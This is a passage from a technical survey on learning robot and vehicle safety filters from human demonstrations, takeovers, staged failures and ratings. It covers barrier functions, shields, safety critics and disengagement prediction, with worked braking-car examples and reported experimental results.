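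The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision and the percentage that reached the goal. The first method, a follow-up by Robey's group, treats the outermost expert states as unsafe. The last column shows results for a barrier function trained with true safety labels.

| Simulated machine | Outermost states unsafe: collision / success | Inferred constraint: collision / success | True labels: collision / success |
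|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0 / 10 | 0 / 81 | 0 / 86 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5 / 95 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car with a fixed speed | 69 / 6 | 2 / 98 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75 / 0 | 17 / 77 | 1.5 / 98 |

Knowing where the expert was tempted helps. For the first three machines, the inferred labels were nearly as good as the true ones. The quadrotor still crashed in 17% of flights, or 9% when the researchers trained the barrier function in every round. It crashed in 66% of flights with another method, which treats as unsafe the outcome of any action the expert was unlikely to take.

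The set-up suited the method, because every expert was a program that filtered the same reference controller through a barrier function. A human driver deviates from any reference controller for many reasons besides safety, such as habit or comfort. Yang and Sibai note that if the expert deviates inside the safe set, the method marks the states the expert avoided as unsafe. This is the same kind of error as treating every takeover as evidence of danger.

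Results also depended heavily on the threshold above which the constraint counts a state as unsafe. The researchers set it to 0.3 for the pendulum, 0.4 for the car and 0.6 for the other two. They suggest trying a range of values and keeping the one that does best on validation data. But counting collisions in validation data requires someone to recognise a collision, so the method still needs some description of failure.

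### Recordings that include accidents

Safe demonstrations don't show where the safe region ends, so some recent methods add examples of failure. In *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) manually drove a wheeled robot around pedestrians for 40 minutes. About 15 minutes were successful runs and 25 were deliberate failures. The robot's top speed of 0.22 m/s limited the damage from failures.

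They label the collision itself as unsafe and leave the nine steps before it, about 1.4 seconds, unlabelled. They then fill in the missing labels during training. For each unlabelled state, they look for the action that would raise the barrier function most. The state counts as safe if this action leads to a state that resembles the labelled data and where the function is positive, and as unsafe otherwise. The boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states can differ from one collision to the next, whereas Expert Intervention Learning marks a fixed number of steps before a takeover as bad.

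Yu and colleagues also train the function to meet the barrier condition only for the safest recorded action in each safe state, since the definition requires no more than that. Earlier methods apply the condition to every recorded action in a safe state. If a person once edged towards a pedestrian and once backed away from the same spot, the function has to meet the condition for both actions.

In 30 runs among moving pedestrians, the robot succeeded in 28 with the new method, compared with 14 with a standard neural barrier function. The best conventional navigation program succeeded in 26, which is too close to 28 to establish a difference. All the new method's failures involved pedestrians who moved in ways the training data didn't cover.

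Failure labels can also come from sensors. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sensor readings to sort a machine's experience into safe and unsafe states, and fits a barrier function during training. The paper bounds the probability of leaving the safe set. These bounds hold for the physical safe set if the learned set lies entirely inside it and the machine starts within the learned set.

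### Barriers computed from camera images

Some failures are easy to see but hard to express in coordinates. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The arm's only inputs were its own position and two camera views. A neural network compressed the images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and learned to predict how actions change it. The failure labels are yes-or-no judgements that a person can make by checking an image for spilled sweets.

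A classifier trained on the labels supplies a margin $\ell(s)$, which is negative after a spill. The barrier function comes from looking ahead with the learned model:

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\;\max_a V(s')\Big\}$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ under action $a$. $V(s)$ is the lowest margin along the best possible future, so it is negative if a spill is unavoidable. The labels thus define the failure set, and the computer works out the unavoidable-failure set.

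An ordinary classifier makes a poor margin because it outputs nearly the same high value for every image without a spill and then drops abruptly. For the braking car, such a margin would be $+1$ everywhere short of the wall and $-1$ at the wall. $V$ would then be $+1$ at any distance from which the car can still stop, so a filter would score coasting and braking the same until the last moment. Nakamura and colleagues prove that the bound on how steeply $V$ can change grows in proportion to the steepness of the margin. They therefore penalise steep slopes between safe and failed examples, which makes the margin decline gradually without extra labels.

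A second problem is that the usual training uses only safe behaviour, so it gives poor estimates for the actions the robot would take to do its job. The researchers fixed this by drawing half the training data from a policy that pursues the task.

They ran 60 trials with each filter, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Safe, but didn't lift the bag | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
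| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Last-moment override | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function with an ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function with a smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented spills, but only the smooth one let the robot do much more of its task. With no spills in 60 trials, the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5%. The method also has no formal guarantee, because the latent state, the predictions and $V$ are all learned approximations.

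Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, do without failure labels and without the expert's actions. Their learner imitates recorded positions while a second network tries to tell the learner's movements from the expert's. They build the second network's score out of a barrier function:

$$q(s,s')=h(s')-h(s)+\alpha h(s)$$

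This quantity is positive when a step from $s$ to $s'$ meets the barrier condition. Training treats everything the expert did as safe and everything the learner does as unsafe, so it has the same bias against unvisited states as inverse constraint learning. The researchers acknowledge that narrow demonstrations can make the result too conservative.

In tests on a small car with obstacles that weren't in the demonstrations, neither of the two versions collided in 20 trials, while the corresponding methods without a barrier function collided in 6 and 10. The version that planned ahead reached the goal 13 times. The other reached it only once, so its lack of collisions is weak evidence that it could avoid obstacles while driving to a goal.

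### The interior of the safe set and its edge

Demonstrations mostly sample the interior of the safe set. Suppose a driver approaches the wall many times at 20 m/s and never brakes harder than 4 m/s², so he always starts braking at least 50 metres away. A method that puts artificial samples around this data will place the edge of the safe set for that speed near 50 metres, although the car can stop in 25. More recordings of the same driver won't move the edge, because it reflects his habits.

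A takeover shows where the supervisor believed the edge of the safe set was. If the supervisor lets the car approach at 20 m/s and takes over at 45 metres, the log shows the car at full speed at least 5 metres closer to the wall than the careful driver ever allowed. The supervisor's correction is also valuable. Robey and colleagues advise experts to demonstrate how to move away from the unsafe set, because such actions make the third family of inequalities easier to satisfy. Ordinary drivers rarely do this, but a supervisor does it in every takeover that responds to danger. However, takeovers leave most of the safe set's interior unexplored, and some have nothing to do with safety.

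No published method appears to fit a control barrier function directly to human takeovers. The closest methods come from Yu and colleagues, who use manual driving that ends in collisions, and Nakamura and colleagues, who use yes-or-no labels of failure. Other researchers have inferred safe sets from interventions, using mathematical forms other than control barrier functions.

One obstacle is that the takeover line usually can't serve as the edge $h=0$. At 46 metres and 20 m/s the supervisor still does nothing, but even full braking can't keep the car out of the last 45 metres. Because the car can't always remain in the states where the supervisor stays passive, those states can't be the safe set of a valid barrier function.

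A takeover may instead mark the point where the barrier condition first requires braking, while $h$ is still positive. For a car travelling at a steady speed, this happens at a distance of

$$d=\frac{v}{\alpha}+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The second term is the stopping distance, and $1/\alpha$ acts like a safety margin in seconds. A takeover at 45 metres and 20 m/s fits braking at 8 m/s² with a one-second margin and braking at 5 m/s² with a quarter-second margin equally well. At 10 m/s, the first combination predicts a takeover at 16.25 metres and the second predicts 12.5 metres. Takeovers at several speeds could therefore separate the supervisor's caution from the car's physical limits, but only if the supervisor keeps the same margin in seconds at every speed, which is doubtful because of reaction delays and changing trust.

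## Shields and safe sets fitted to takeover data

A takeover line can bound a safe set if it moves farther from the wall as the car speeds up, but not if it stays at a fixed distance. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) fit boundaries that depend on how the machine is moving. They assume that supervisors mentally simulate the machine, perhaps with mistaken ideas about what it can do, and step in when the simulated machine is running out of room.

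### The machine the supervisor imagines

The method starts from the same kind of value function $V(s)$ that Nakamura and colleagues used for their robot arm. Here $V(s)$ is the smallest clearance from any obstacle if the machine steers as well as possible under the worst possible disturbances. The supervisor has their own version of $V$, based on the machine as they imagine it, and intervenes when its value falls to a margin $\mu$, give or take some random error.

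To find the imagined machine, the researchers compute $V$ for a library of candidates, such as cars with different turning rates. For each candidate, they look up the values at the $p$ states where the person intervened and take the mean and variance:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^{p}V(s_j),\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^{p}\big(V(s_j)-\hat\mu\big)^2$$

They then pick the candidate with the highest likelihood. With normally distributed errors, the likelihood is $(2\pi e\,\hat\sigma^2)^{-p/2}$, so this is the candidate whose values are most similar across the interventions.

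For the braking car, $V$ is the distance left after an emergency stop, $d-v^2/2b$. Suppose the supervisor takes over at 46 metres when the car is driving at 20 m/s, at 27 metres when it is driving at 15 m/s, and at 15 metres when it is driving at 10 m/s.

| Imagined braking | $V$ at 20 m/s | $V$ at 15 m/s | $V$ at 10 m/s | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² (true) | 21.0 | 12.9 | 8.8 | 14.2 | 5.1 |
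| 5 m/s² | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 m/s² | −4.0 | −1.1 | 2.5 | −0.9 | 2.7 |

The fit gives a margin of 5.2 metres and an imagined car that brakes at 5 m/s². A filter can then always keep the real car outside $d=5.2+v^2/10$, because the real car can do anything the weaker imagined car can.

The fit can still be wrong about what the supervisor believes. A supervisor who knows the true brakes but allows one second to react would take over at 45, 29.1 and 16.3 metres. The candidate with 5 m/s² would again fit best, with values between 5 and 6.6. The mistake hardly matters at the speeds in the log, but at 30 m/s the fitted line would be at 96 metres, about 10 metres further out than the supervisor's own.

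### Supervising a team of simulated cars

McPherson and colleagues tested the method with 12 people. Participants first drove a simulated car for a minute to learn how it moved. They then watched cars head for an obstacle and chose when to step in, which gave 440 interventions to fit.

In the main task, each participant supervised teams of cars crossing a screen with ten obstacles. A car had a 20% chance of failing to detect an obstacle, and the participant then had to remove the obstacle before the car hit it. Participants lost half as many points for a removal as for a crash. A removal was unnecessary if every nearby car had detected the obstacle and would have steered around it.

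The teams differed only in where the cars began to turn away. The researchers also used the earlier interventions to predict how many needless removals each boundary would cause, relative to the physical one.

| Boundary where cars turned | Needless removals per trial | Predicted, relative to physical | Observed, relative to physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Fitted to the participant | 7.31 | 55% | 58% |
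| Physical limit for an obstacle of twice the size | 4.68 | 29% | 37% |

The fitted boundary reduced needless removals by 42% ($p=0.03$). The boundary helps because a car that has detected an obstacle turns before the participant starts to worry, so a car that keeps going has probably failed to detect one. Some needless removals remain because $\hat\mu$ is an average, and people sometimes step in earlier. If the cars turned at $\hat\mu+2\hat\sigma$, the model predicts that they would avoid about 97% of the states where people intervened.

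However, doubling the size of the obstacle worked at least as well and required no data about the participant. The difference between the two cautious boundaries wasn't significant, and participants had no detectable preference between them. The fitted boundary also didn't significantly increase trust compared with the physical one. Its potential advantage was shorter detours for 9 of the 11 people in the analysis, but the task gave participants little reason to care about detour length.

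The researchers planned to exclude anyone whose fitted boundary let cars get closer than the physical limit. Excluding them makes sense for a study of needless interventions, but it leaves out the supervisors whose boundaries would be dangerous to copy.

Scobee (2020), in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a person reveals the boundary only when the machine already seems to be behaving unsafely, so every data point requires a situation the supervisor wants to avoid. Scobee therefore developed a method for inferring constraints from safe demonstrations instead.

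### A limit on disagreement

The boundary can also be a limit on how unsure the policy is, which requires no model of the machine's motion. HG-DAgger sets this limit from how much its neural networks disagree at takeovers. Kelly and colleagues measure the disagreement, or doubt, as

$$\text{doubt}(s)=\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\text{steering})^2+\operatorname{Var}(\text{speed})^2}$$

where each variance measures the spread of the networks' proposals. The limit $\tau$ averages only the last quarter of takeovers, because those involved policies most like the finished one.

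To test the limit $\tau$, the researchers started a simulated car in difficult positions, with a parked car less than 8 metres ahead in each of two lanes. When the doubt at the start was below $\tau$, the car had 0.6 collisions per kilometre and left the road 0.6 times per kilometre. When the doubt was above $\tau$, these rates were 7.5 and 12.1. The limit separated situations that looked similar but differed greatly in risk. In another test, with 40 arrangements of obstacles, $\tau$ was close to the best possible limit for telling free road from obstacles and the area off the road.

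But a collision every 1.6 kilometres is not safe, so being below the limit indicates only lower risk. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the test with obstacles also counts all free road as safe, including places where a crash is already unavoidable. They suggested that the limit could trigger a switch to a more cautious controller, but didn't test this.

A switch that used the average doubt at past takeovers as its limit would miss some situations where a human would take over. Suppose the last four takeovers happened at doubts of 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.12. Their mean is 0.05, so a switch set to this value would have reacted to only one of the four. Doubt can also be low when the networks are wrong, because it measures how unfamiliar a situation is to them, and networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

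Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show both kinds of error in a driving simulator. In one case, the car ahead suddenly turned right and the human supervisor took over, but the networks' disagreement stayed below the fixed limit for requesting help. In another, the disagreement triggered a request for help on a bend that the policy could already handle.

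Their method, AIM, learns a score for when to ask for help. In states where a human took control, it trains the score towards −1 for the human's action and +1 for the machine's action if the two differ by more than a set tolerance. Another rule spreads these scores to earlier states, so that the machine can ask before it makes a mistake. As the machine's actions become more like the human's, fewer of them score +1 and requests become rarer. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement in takeover cost and learning efficiency over Thrifty-DAgger, a method based on uncertainty. AIM treats any large departure from the human's action as a reason to ask, so a safe but different route can also trigger a request.

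### Automatic emergency stops

Ainsworth and colleagues automate the emergency stop, mainly to speed up learning. They record $n$ runs by an expert and estimate the probability $\hat h(s)$ that the expert visits state $s$ during a run. They then remove the least visited states until the probabilities of the removed states add up to an allowance $\xi$. During training, entering a removed state triggers the stop.

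If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a run lasts $H$ steps, the best policy in the remaining region falls short of the expert by at most

$$(\xi+\epsilon)H\quad\text{with probability at least}\quad 1-|S|\,e^{-2\epsilon^2n/|S|^2}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ allows for errors in the estimated probabilities. This guarantee needs a lot of data. With 16 states and $\epsilon=0.1$, it takes about 74,000 expert runs to reach 95% confidence. In practice, as few as 10 runs produced a good region in a small grid world where the learner crosses a slippery frozen lake.

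Removing half of the lake's states made learning much faster and only slightly reduced the final reward. For two continuous tasks, the researchers used the highest and lowest values of each state variable in runs by a good policy. In 48 training runs per task, the stops helped a program balance a pendulum instead of spinning it, and a simulated cheetah run instead of flipping over and scooting along.

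A region that speeds up learning can be a poor guide to danger. Suppose an expert driver uses the hard shoulder on one trip in 200 to avoid an accident. The shoulder has a visiting probability of 0.005, so an allowance of 0.01 is enough to exclude it from the region. Excluding it reduces average reward only slightly, as the bound implies, but also removes an escape route.

The region can also permit useless behaviour. The expert always visits the starting position, so a robot that stays there never triggers a stop. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest using a separate region for each time step, or stopping the robot when it visits a state more often than the expert did. They left both for future work.

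### Ratings that adjust a shield

A shield is a filter that limits which actions a machine can choose. Marta, Pek and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adjust a shield until people consider the resulting behaviour safe. They argue that formal methods often restrict a machine too much because they assume its surroundings behave like an adversary.

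The engineer chooses the form of the shield and leaves one number open, such as the minimum distance from people. The machine trains under the current shield, then people watch examples of its learned behavior and rate them from "very unsafe" to "very safe". Each rating becomes a suggested value for the open number. "Fine" keeps the current estimate, and the other ratings shift it by fixed amounts. This repeats with the updated shield until further feedback barely changes the estimate.

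Pek (2022), in *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*, gives the formula for the update. The estimate begins with mean $m_0$ and variance $v_0$. After $n$ samples of feedback with mean $\bar x$ and variance $v$, the new variance and mean are

$$v_1=\frac{1}{n/v+1/v_0},\qquad m_1=v_1\Big(\frac{m_0}{v_0}+\frac{n\bar x}{v}\Big)$$

Suppose a shield initially caps a spacecraft's main engine at 95% of its power, with a prior variance of $v_0=0.01$. Four samples with a mean of 85% and a variance of 0.02 lower the cap to 88%. The samples are drawn from a normal distribution fitted to people's ratings, so $n$ is the number of draws, not the number of people. Drawing 40 samples instead would lower the cap to 85.5% and make the estimate look far more certain, even though no ratings had been added.

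In a lunar landing simulation, where using more than 85% of the engine's power counted as unsafe, the cap converged to the right value even when half of the simulated feedback was random, though this took longer. Marta and colleagues then ran two user studies with a mobile robot moving around people, and report that the shield converged to behaviour that people perceived as safe. This result is about perceived safety, so a distance that feels comfortable could still be too short if the robot's brakes are weaker than they appear.

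Pek also describes shields based on advice given after a failure. A simulated robot kept getting stuck on carpets while delivering coffee, and a person without technical training advised it never to enter them. The robot never completed the delivery without a shield, but always did after being retrained with one that removed moves onto carpets. However, the rule has nothing to do with danger and would block a delivery to a carpeted room.

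### Failed runs and adjustable safety levels

Prabhakar and Billard (2021), in *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, let each user choose how cautious the filter should be. They developed the method for robotic wheelchairs, which are hard to steer, so users are likely to produce failed runs as well as successful ones. Each run gets one safety rating $r$, which is negative for a failure and higher for safer successes. The algorithm fits a barrier function $h$ by solving

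$$\min_{h,\,\zeta\ge0}\;\|h\|+C\sum_j\zeta_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(s_i)\ge r_{\text{success}},\quad h(s_j)\le r_{\text{failure}}+\zeta_j$$

The first inequality applies to every point of a successful run and the second to every point of a failed one. The slack $\zeta_j$ lets a point in a failed run violate its inequality, with a penalty set by $C$. Suppose successes have a rating of 0.5 and failures −0.5. At a starting point that both kinds of run share, $h$ has to be at least 0.5, so the second inequality needs a slack of 1, which is penalized. No successful run includes the point of collision, so $h$ can be −0.5 there without any slack. The algorithm can thus locate the danger without anyone marking when the run went wrong.

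A user's preferred level then sets the filter's boundary. In the researchers' simulation, a successful run's rating was five times its closest distance to an obstacle, so a run whose closest distance was 0.2 units had a rating of 1. A bold user might accept any state with $h\ge0$, while a cautious one might require $h\ge1$.

The function was negative inside the obstacle, even though the failed runs stopped at its edge. It also gave a lower score to an area away from the obstacle with few successful runs, so a safe stretch of a failed run can still look dangerous. The evidence is preliminary because the test had a single obstacle on a 2D plane and the ratings came from a formula. Tests with a real wheelchair and users' own ratings were still being planned.

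### The perceived boundary and the physical one

If the braking car's filter uses the physical limit, it lets the car drive at 20 m/s until 25 metres from the wall. A supervisor who takes over at 45 metres will therefore intervene on every approach and never see the filter work. If the filter uses the supervisor's boundary instead, the car brakes earlier and the supervisor can leave it alone, but the car loses 20 metres of usable road. That loss is small in an empty car park but might close off an aisle in a narrow warehouse.

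Copying the supervisor is dangerous when the supervisor overestimates the machine, as on the slippery road in the braking example. McPherson and colleagues' method can avoid this danger by considering only imagined machines that are no more agile than the real one, but this requires knowing what the real machine can do.

When the physical limit is known, a filter can respect it and still act early enough to reassure people. In the racing study by Oh and colleagues, the gradual and last-moment filters used the same learned estimate of the physical limit. The gradual filter intervened more often (30.3% of the time, compared with 19.7%), but its average correction was much smaller (0.184, compared with 0.305 on the researchers' scale). Drivers were more satisfied with the gradual filter, so the size and suddenness of corrections seem to matter more to people than their frequency.

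Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, fit the timing and strength of a filter's response to the individual. A person steers a drone with a device that pushes back when the drone approaches an obstacle. Afterwards, the person watches a replay and marks the force they would have preferred at a few moments. The algorithm fills in the moments between and adjusts two gains, $k_1$ and $k_2$, until the filter produces similar forces. The gains belong to a barrier condition for machines whose controls change their acceleration:

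$$\ddot h+k_2\dot h+k_1h\ge0$$

The function $h$ stays fixed, so the obstacles keep their shape and only the response to them changes. Different types of obstacle can have different gains, for example so that warnings are earlier and stronger near pedestrians than near walls. Learning reduced the mismatch between the forces people wanted and those they felt, both in simulation and on hardware.

If $h$ is the distance to a wall and the machine approaches at a steady speed $v$, the force begins at a distance of $k_2v/k_1$. At 20 m/s, gains of $k_1=0.25$ and $k_2=1$ give a warning at 80 metres, and gains of 1 and 2 give one at 40 metres. Either pair of gains would stop the braking car in time if the filter controlled it. But a user who wants no force until 20 metres would be warned too late, because the car needs 25 metres to stop. In Zhang and Tron's system, the force is only advice and the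 operator keeps full control, so fixing the obstacles' shape doesn't guarantee that the drone avoids them.

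## Safety critics trained on failures and on takeovers

A boundary fitted to takeovers shows where the supervisor steps in, but not how likely an accident is. A safety critic estimates that likelihood using a value function that counts accidents instead of reward, so it can flag an action many steps before the accident. A critic trained on recorded crashes may miss the crashes that a supervisor prevented, while one trained on takeovers predicts the supervisor's behaviour, including needless takeovers.

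### From one accident to a forecast

Let $c_t$ be 1 if state $s_t$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a failure ends the run. The critic for a policy $\pi$ then satisfies this Bellman equation:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

If $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=1$, the value is the probability that the machine ever fails. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.95$, an action that causes a crash at the next step half the time, and is otherwise safe, has a value of 0.475. An earlier action that always leads to this one has a value of about 0.45, although no crash directly follows it. The equation thus also assigns risk to earlier actions that lead to a crash, whereas Expert Intervention Learning needs a fixed-length window to do this.

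A safety filter compares the value with a threshold $\varepsilon$, and the discount affects how early the filter reacts. Suppose the braking car approaches the wall at 20 m/s, makes ten decisions a second and never brakes. The crash is certain, but because the car travels 2 metres per step, the value at $d$ metres from the wall is $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{d/2}$. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the filter reacts at about 47 metres if the discount is 0.95 and at about 23 metres if it is 0.9. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so the second filter reacts too late.

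The forecast also depends on the policy $\pi$. If the car will brake in time, coasting at 47 metres carries no risk.

### Rejecting an action or switching to a recovery policy

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses two policies. The task policy is trained to maximize reward, and the recovery policy is trained to reduce $Q_{\text{risk}}$. If the task policy proposes an action whose $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

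The critic needs examples of failure, so the researchers deliberately created some before training began, for example by steering a simulated robot towards the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm had to pull out a block without toppling the others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance, although the main experiments used 20,000.

After a rescue, the critic's log contains the action the machine carried out, while the task policy's log pairs the action the policy proposed with the outcome of the rescue. The task policy therefore learns that proposing a risky action leads to a detour. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely succeeded.

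Thananjeyan and colleagues found that Recovery RL's ratio of successes to failures during training was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times in a test with a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. Most of the competing methods used the same critic but trained a single policy to balance reward and risk, so the improvement came largely from how Recovery RL used the critic's predictions. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a failure happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy didn't prevent the failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the critic to decide when to call a human supervisor if a recovery policy is hard to learn.

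*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduces SQRL, which uses a safety critic without a recovery policy. SQRL samples several actions, discards those whose estimated risk is above a threshold and chooses among the rest. If none remain, it takes the least risky of the samples. The critic first trains where failures are tolerable and then constrains learning on a harder task. A simulated four-legged robot that was learning to walk faster fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often without it. In another simulation, a threshold of 0.05 made the program go around two lava pits, while a threshold of 0.2 let it cross the narrow bridge between them. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared critics on a simple system with a known safe set. SQRL's critic identified most of this set, but its accuracy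 depended heavily on the threshold.

Srinivasan and colleagues also explain how a critic can become too pessimistic. Early in training, the machine acts almost at random, so even a cautious action is often followed by a reckless one that causes an accident. A critic trained on this whole history rates the cautious action as dangerous too. SQRL therefore trains its critic on recent runs in which the filter was active.

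A new critic can also be too optimistic about actions it has rarely seen. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, counter this by adding a term to the training loss that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the log. Unfamiliar actions then look dangerous until experience shows otherwise. The threshold adapts to the recent failure rate $\hat V$:

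$$\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V)$$

Here $\chi$ is the limit on the probability of failure per episode. With $\gamma=0.99$, a limit of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the failure rate exceeds the limit, the threshold becomes negative, and the method picks the least risky of up to 100 sampled actions.

This cut failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods in simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks. But even with a limit of zero, the machines failed quite a few times early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. A critic that starts without any examples of failure needs some to learn from.

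### Failures staged in advance

A person can supply those examples before the machine starts exploring. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) remotely steered a robot arm into the kinds of failure it was likely to cause by itself, such as pushing a fragile object into a wall. They also recorded successful runs and escapes from near-failures. Collecting all three kinds of example took 30 to 60 minutes per task.

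Their critic is a learned model of the environment that simulates the next few steps of the current policy and adds up the predicted failures. If the total is too high, a recovery policy trained on the recorded escapes takes over. Across three tasks with a real robot arm, this reduced failures by 73.1% and improved performance by 11.3% compared with the same learning algorithm without protection. The failure count is the number of failing steps over 50 training episodes per task, so one long failure can count for more than several short ones.

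Li and colleagues also replaced their critic with the one from Recovery RL in four simulated tasks. Failures rose 92%, from 879 to 1,687 episodes, in a task with a rolling ball, and 14% to 32% in the others. The 14% difference is well within the variation between training runs. Looking ahead with a model seems to help most when objects keep moving after the robot touches them. Their own critic still allowed hundreds or thousands of failures over a million steps in each task.

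### Predicting disengagements

Self-driving companies already have many labels in their records of disengagements, the moments when a vehicle's automated system stops driving. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) used disengagements to train a small robot to follow pavements. A person walked behind the robot with a remote control and switched off its autonomy when it hit an obstacle, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do one of these. Six hours of driving over 17.4 km produced 34,800 data points and 1,926 disengagements.

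LaND trains a network to take a camera image and a sequence of $H$ steering commands and predict the probability of disengagement $\hat d$ at each step. A planner then searches for the commands that minimise

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\Big(\hat d_{t+h}+\alpha\,\|a_{t+h}-g\|^2\Big)$$

where $g$ is the desired heading. The robot carries out the first command and plans again. Unlike a critic based on the Bellman equation, this network forecasts the result of a particular plan, so it doesn't have to assume that the robot will follow a fixed policy afterwards.

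The test routes had no junctions, so Kahn and colleagues set $\alpha=0$, which left avoiding disengagements as the robot's only goal. A robot with that goal could have done nothing useful, like the delivery robot that circles in the lobby, but this one controlled only its heading, so it couldn't avoid disengagements by standing still.

On 2.3 km of new pavements, LaND travelled an average of 87.5 metres between disengagements. Imitation of the recorded driving averaged 13.4 metres, and a reinforcement learning method with a penalty of 1 for each disengagement averaged 2 metres. Since the reinforcement learning method also learned from disengagements, that signal alone doesn't explain LaND's success. Further training on data from 1.3 km of new pavement raised LaND's average on that stretch from 101 to 218 metres.

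The score counts disengagements too, so it measures how well the robot satisfies its supervisor. A harmless turn into an empty driveway counts as much as a collision. Kahn and colleagues also drew half of each training batch from sequences that ended in a disengagement. This inflates the predicted probabilities, as balanced training did for the Blocker.

*Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) predicted disengagements of BMW test cars using data from 14 hours of automated driving. One network used camera images to recognise difficult situations, such as crowded intersections, several seconds ahead. A second used data such as speed and steering to detect sudden changes just before a disengagement. The average of their outputs predicted disengagements seven seconds ahead with more than 85% accuracy and a false-positive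 rate of 20%.

That false-positive rate would be a problem on ordinary roads. If a car disengaged once an hour and the system made a prediction every ten seconds, the system would give about 72 false warnings an hour.

TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance* reports that the data covered around 2,500 situations in which the driver had to intervene, and that the system can recognise only the kinds of situation it has seen before. The car's automatic safety measures triggered some disengagements and the driver triggered others, so the label does not reflect human judgement alone. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* uses more than 2,600 disengagements from BMW test cars and predicts them from the car's planned path. It improved by more than 3% on earlier methods that used similarly compact data.

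### Learning when to ask for help

A predictor can also learn to recognise when a machine is stuck. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) defines a state as irreversible if the machine can't recover from it without outside help, for example after an arm has knocked an object off the table. The paper's method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognise these states and requests a reset when the predicted probability that the current state is irreversible exceeds 50%. The machine is also penalised for entering these states, so it learns to avoid them.

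Labeling takes few answers from a reviewer because a stuck machine stays stuck until someone resets it. The reviewer looks at the middle of a run. If the machine is already stuck, the first irreversible state came at or before that point; otherwise it came later. Repeating this check on the half that contains the first irreversible state locates it in a run of 100,000 steps with about 17 answers. In a simulated maze, 3,260 answers were enough to label 200,000 states.

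In two simulated manipulation tasks, PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. But if the agent rarely gets stuck early in training, the classifier may later mistake a stuck state for a reversible one and delay the request for help. In the maze, the classifier wrongly marked safe areas away from the goal as irreversible. This helped the agent reach that goal, but would prevent it from reaching a different one.

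The labelling shortcut doesn't work for danger in general, because a safe state at the end of a run doesn't show that the earlier states were safe. A car can be seconds from a crash and then end up safe because its supervisor braked.

### How a rescue hides an accident

Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 supervised runs. The supervisor takes over in 100 of them, and 10 of these would otherwise have ended in a crash. In two more runs, the supervisor fails to step in and the robot crashes. Without supervision, there would have been 12 crashes.

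The table shows the average risk per run that a critic would learn from each kind of label, assuming a perfect fit and no discount.

| Event the critic counts | Runs with the event | Learned risk | Dangerous runs included | Harmless runs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded crash | 2 | 0.2% | 2 of 12 | 0 |
| Takeover | 100 | 10% | 10 of 12 | 90 |
| Takeover or recorded crash | 102 | 10.2% | 12 of 12 | 90 |
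| Crash if nobody intervened | 12 | 1.2% | 12 of 12 | 0 |

The critic trained on recorded crashes estimates a risk of 0.2%, which is correct for the robot and supervisor together but only a sixth of the robot's risk when it acts alone. This is because the policy in the Bellman equation is whatever controlled the machine in the log, including the supervisor.

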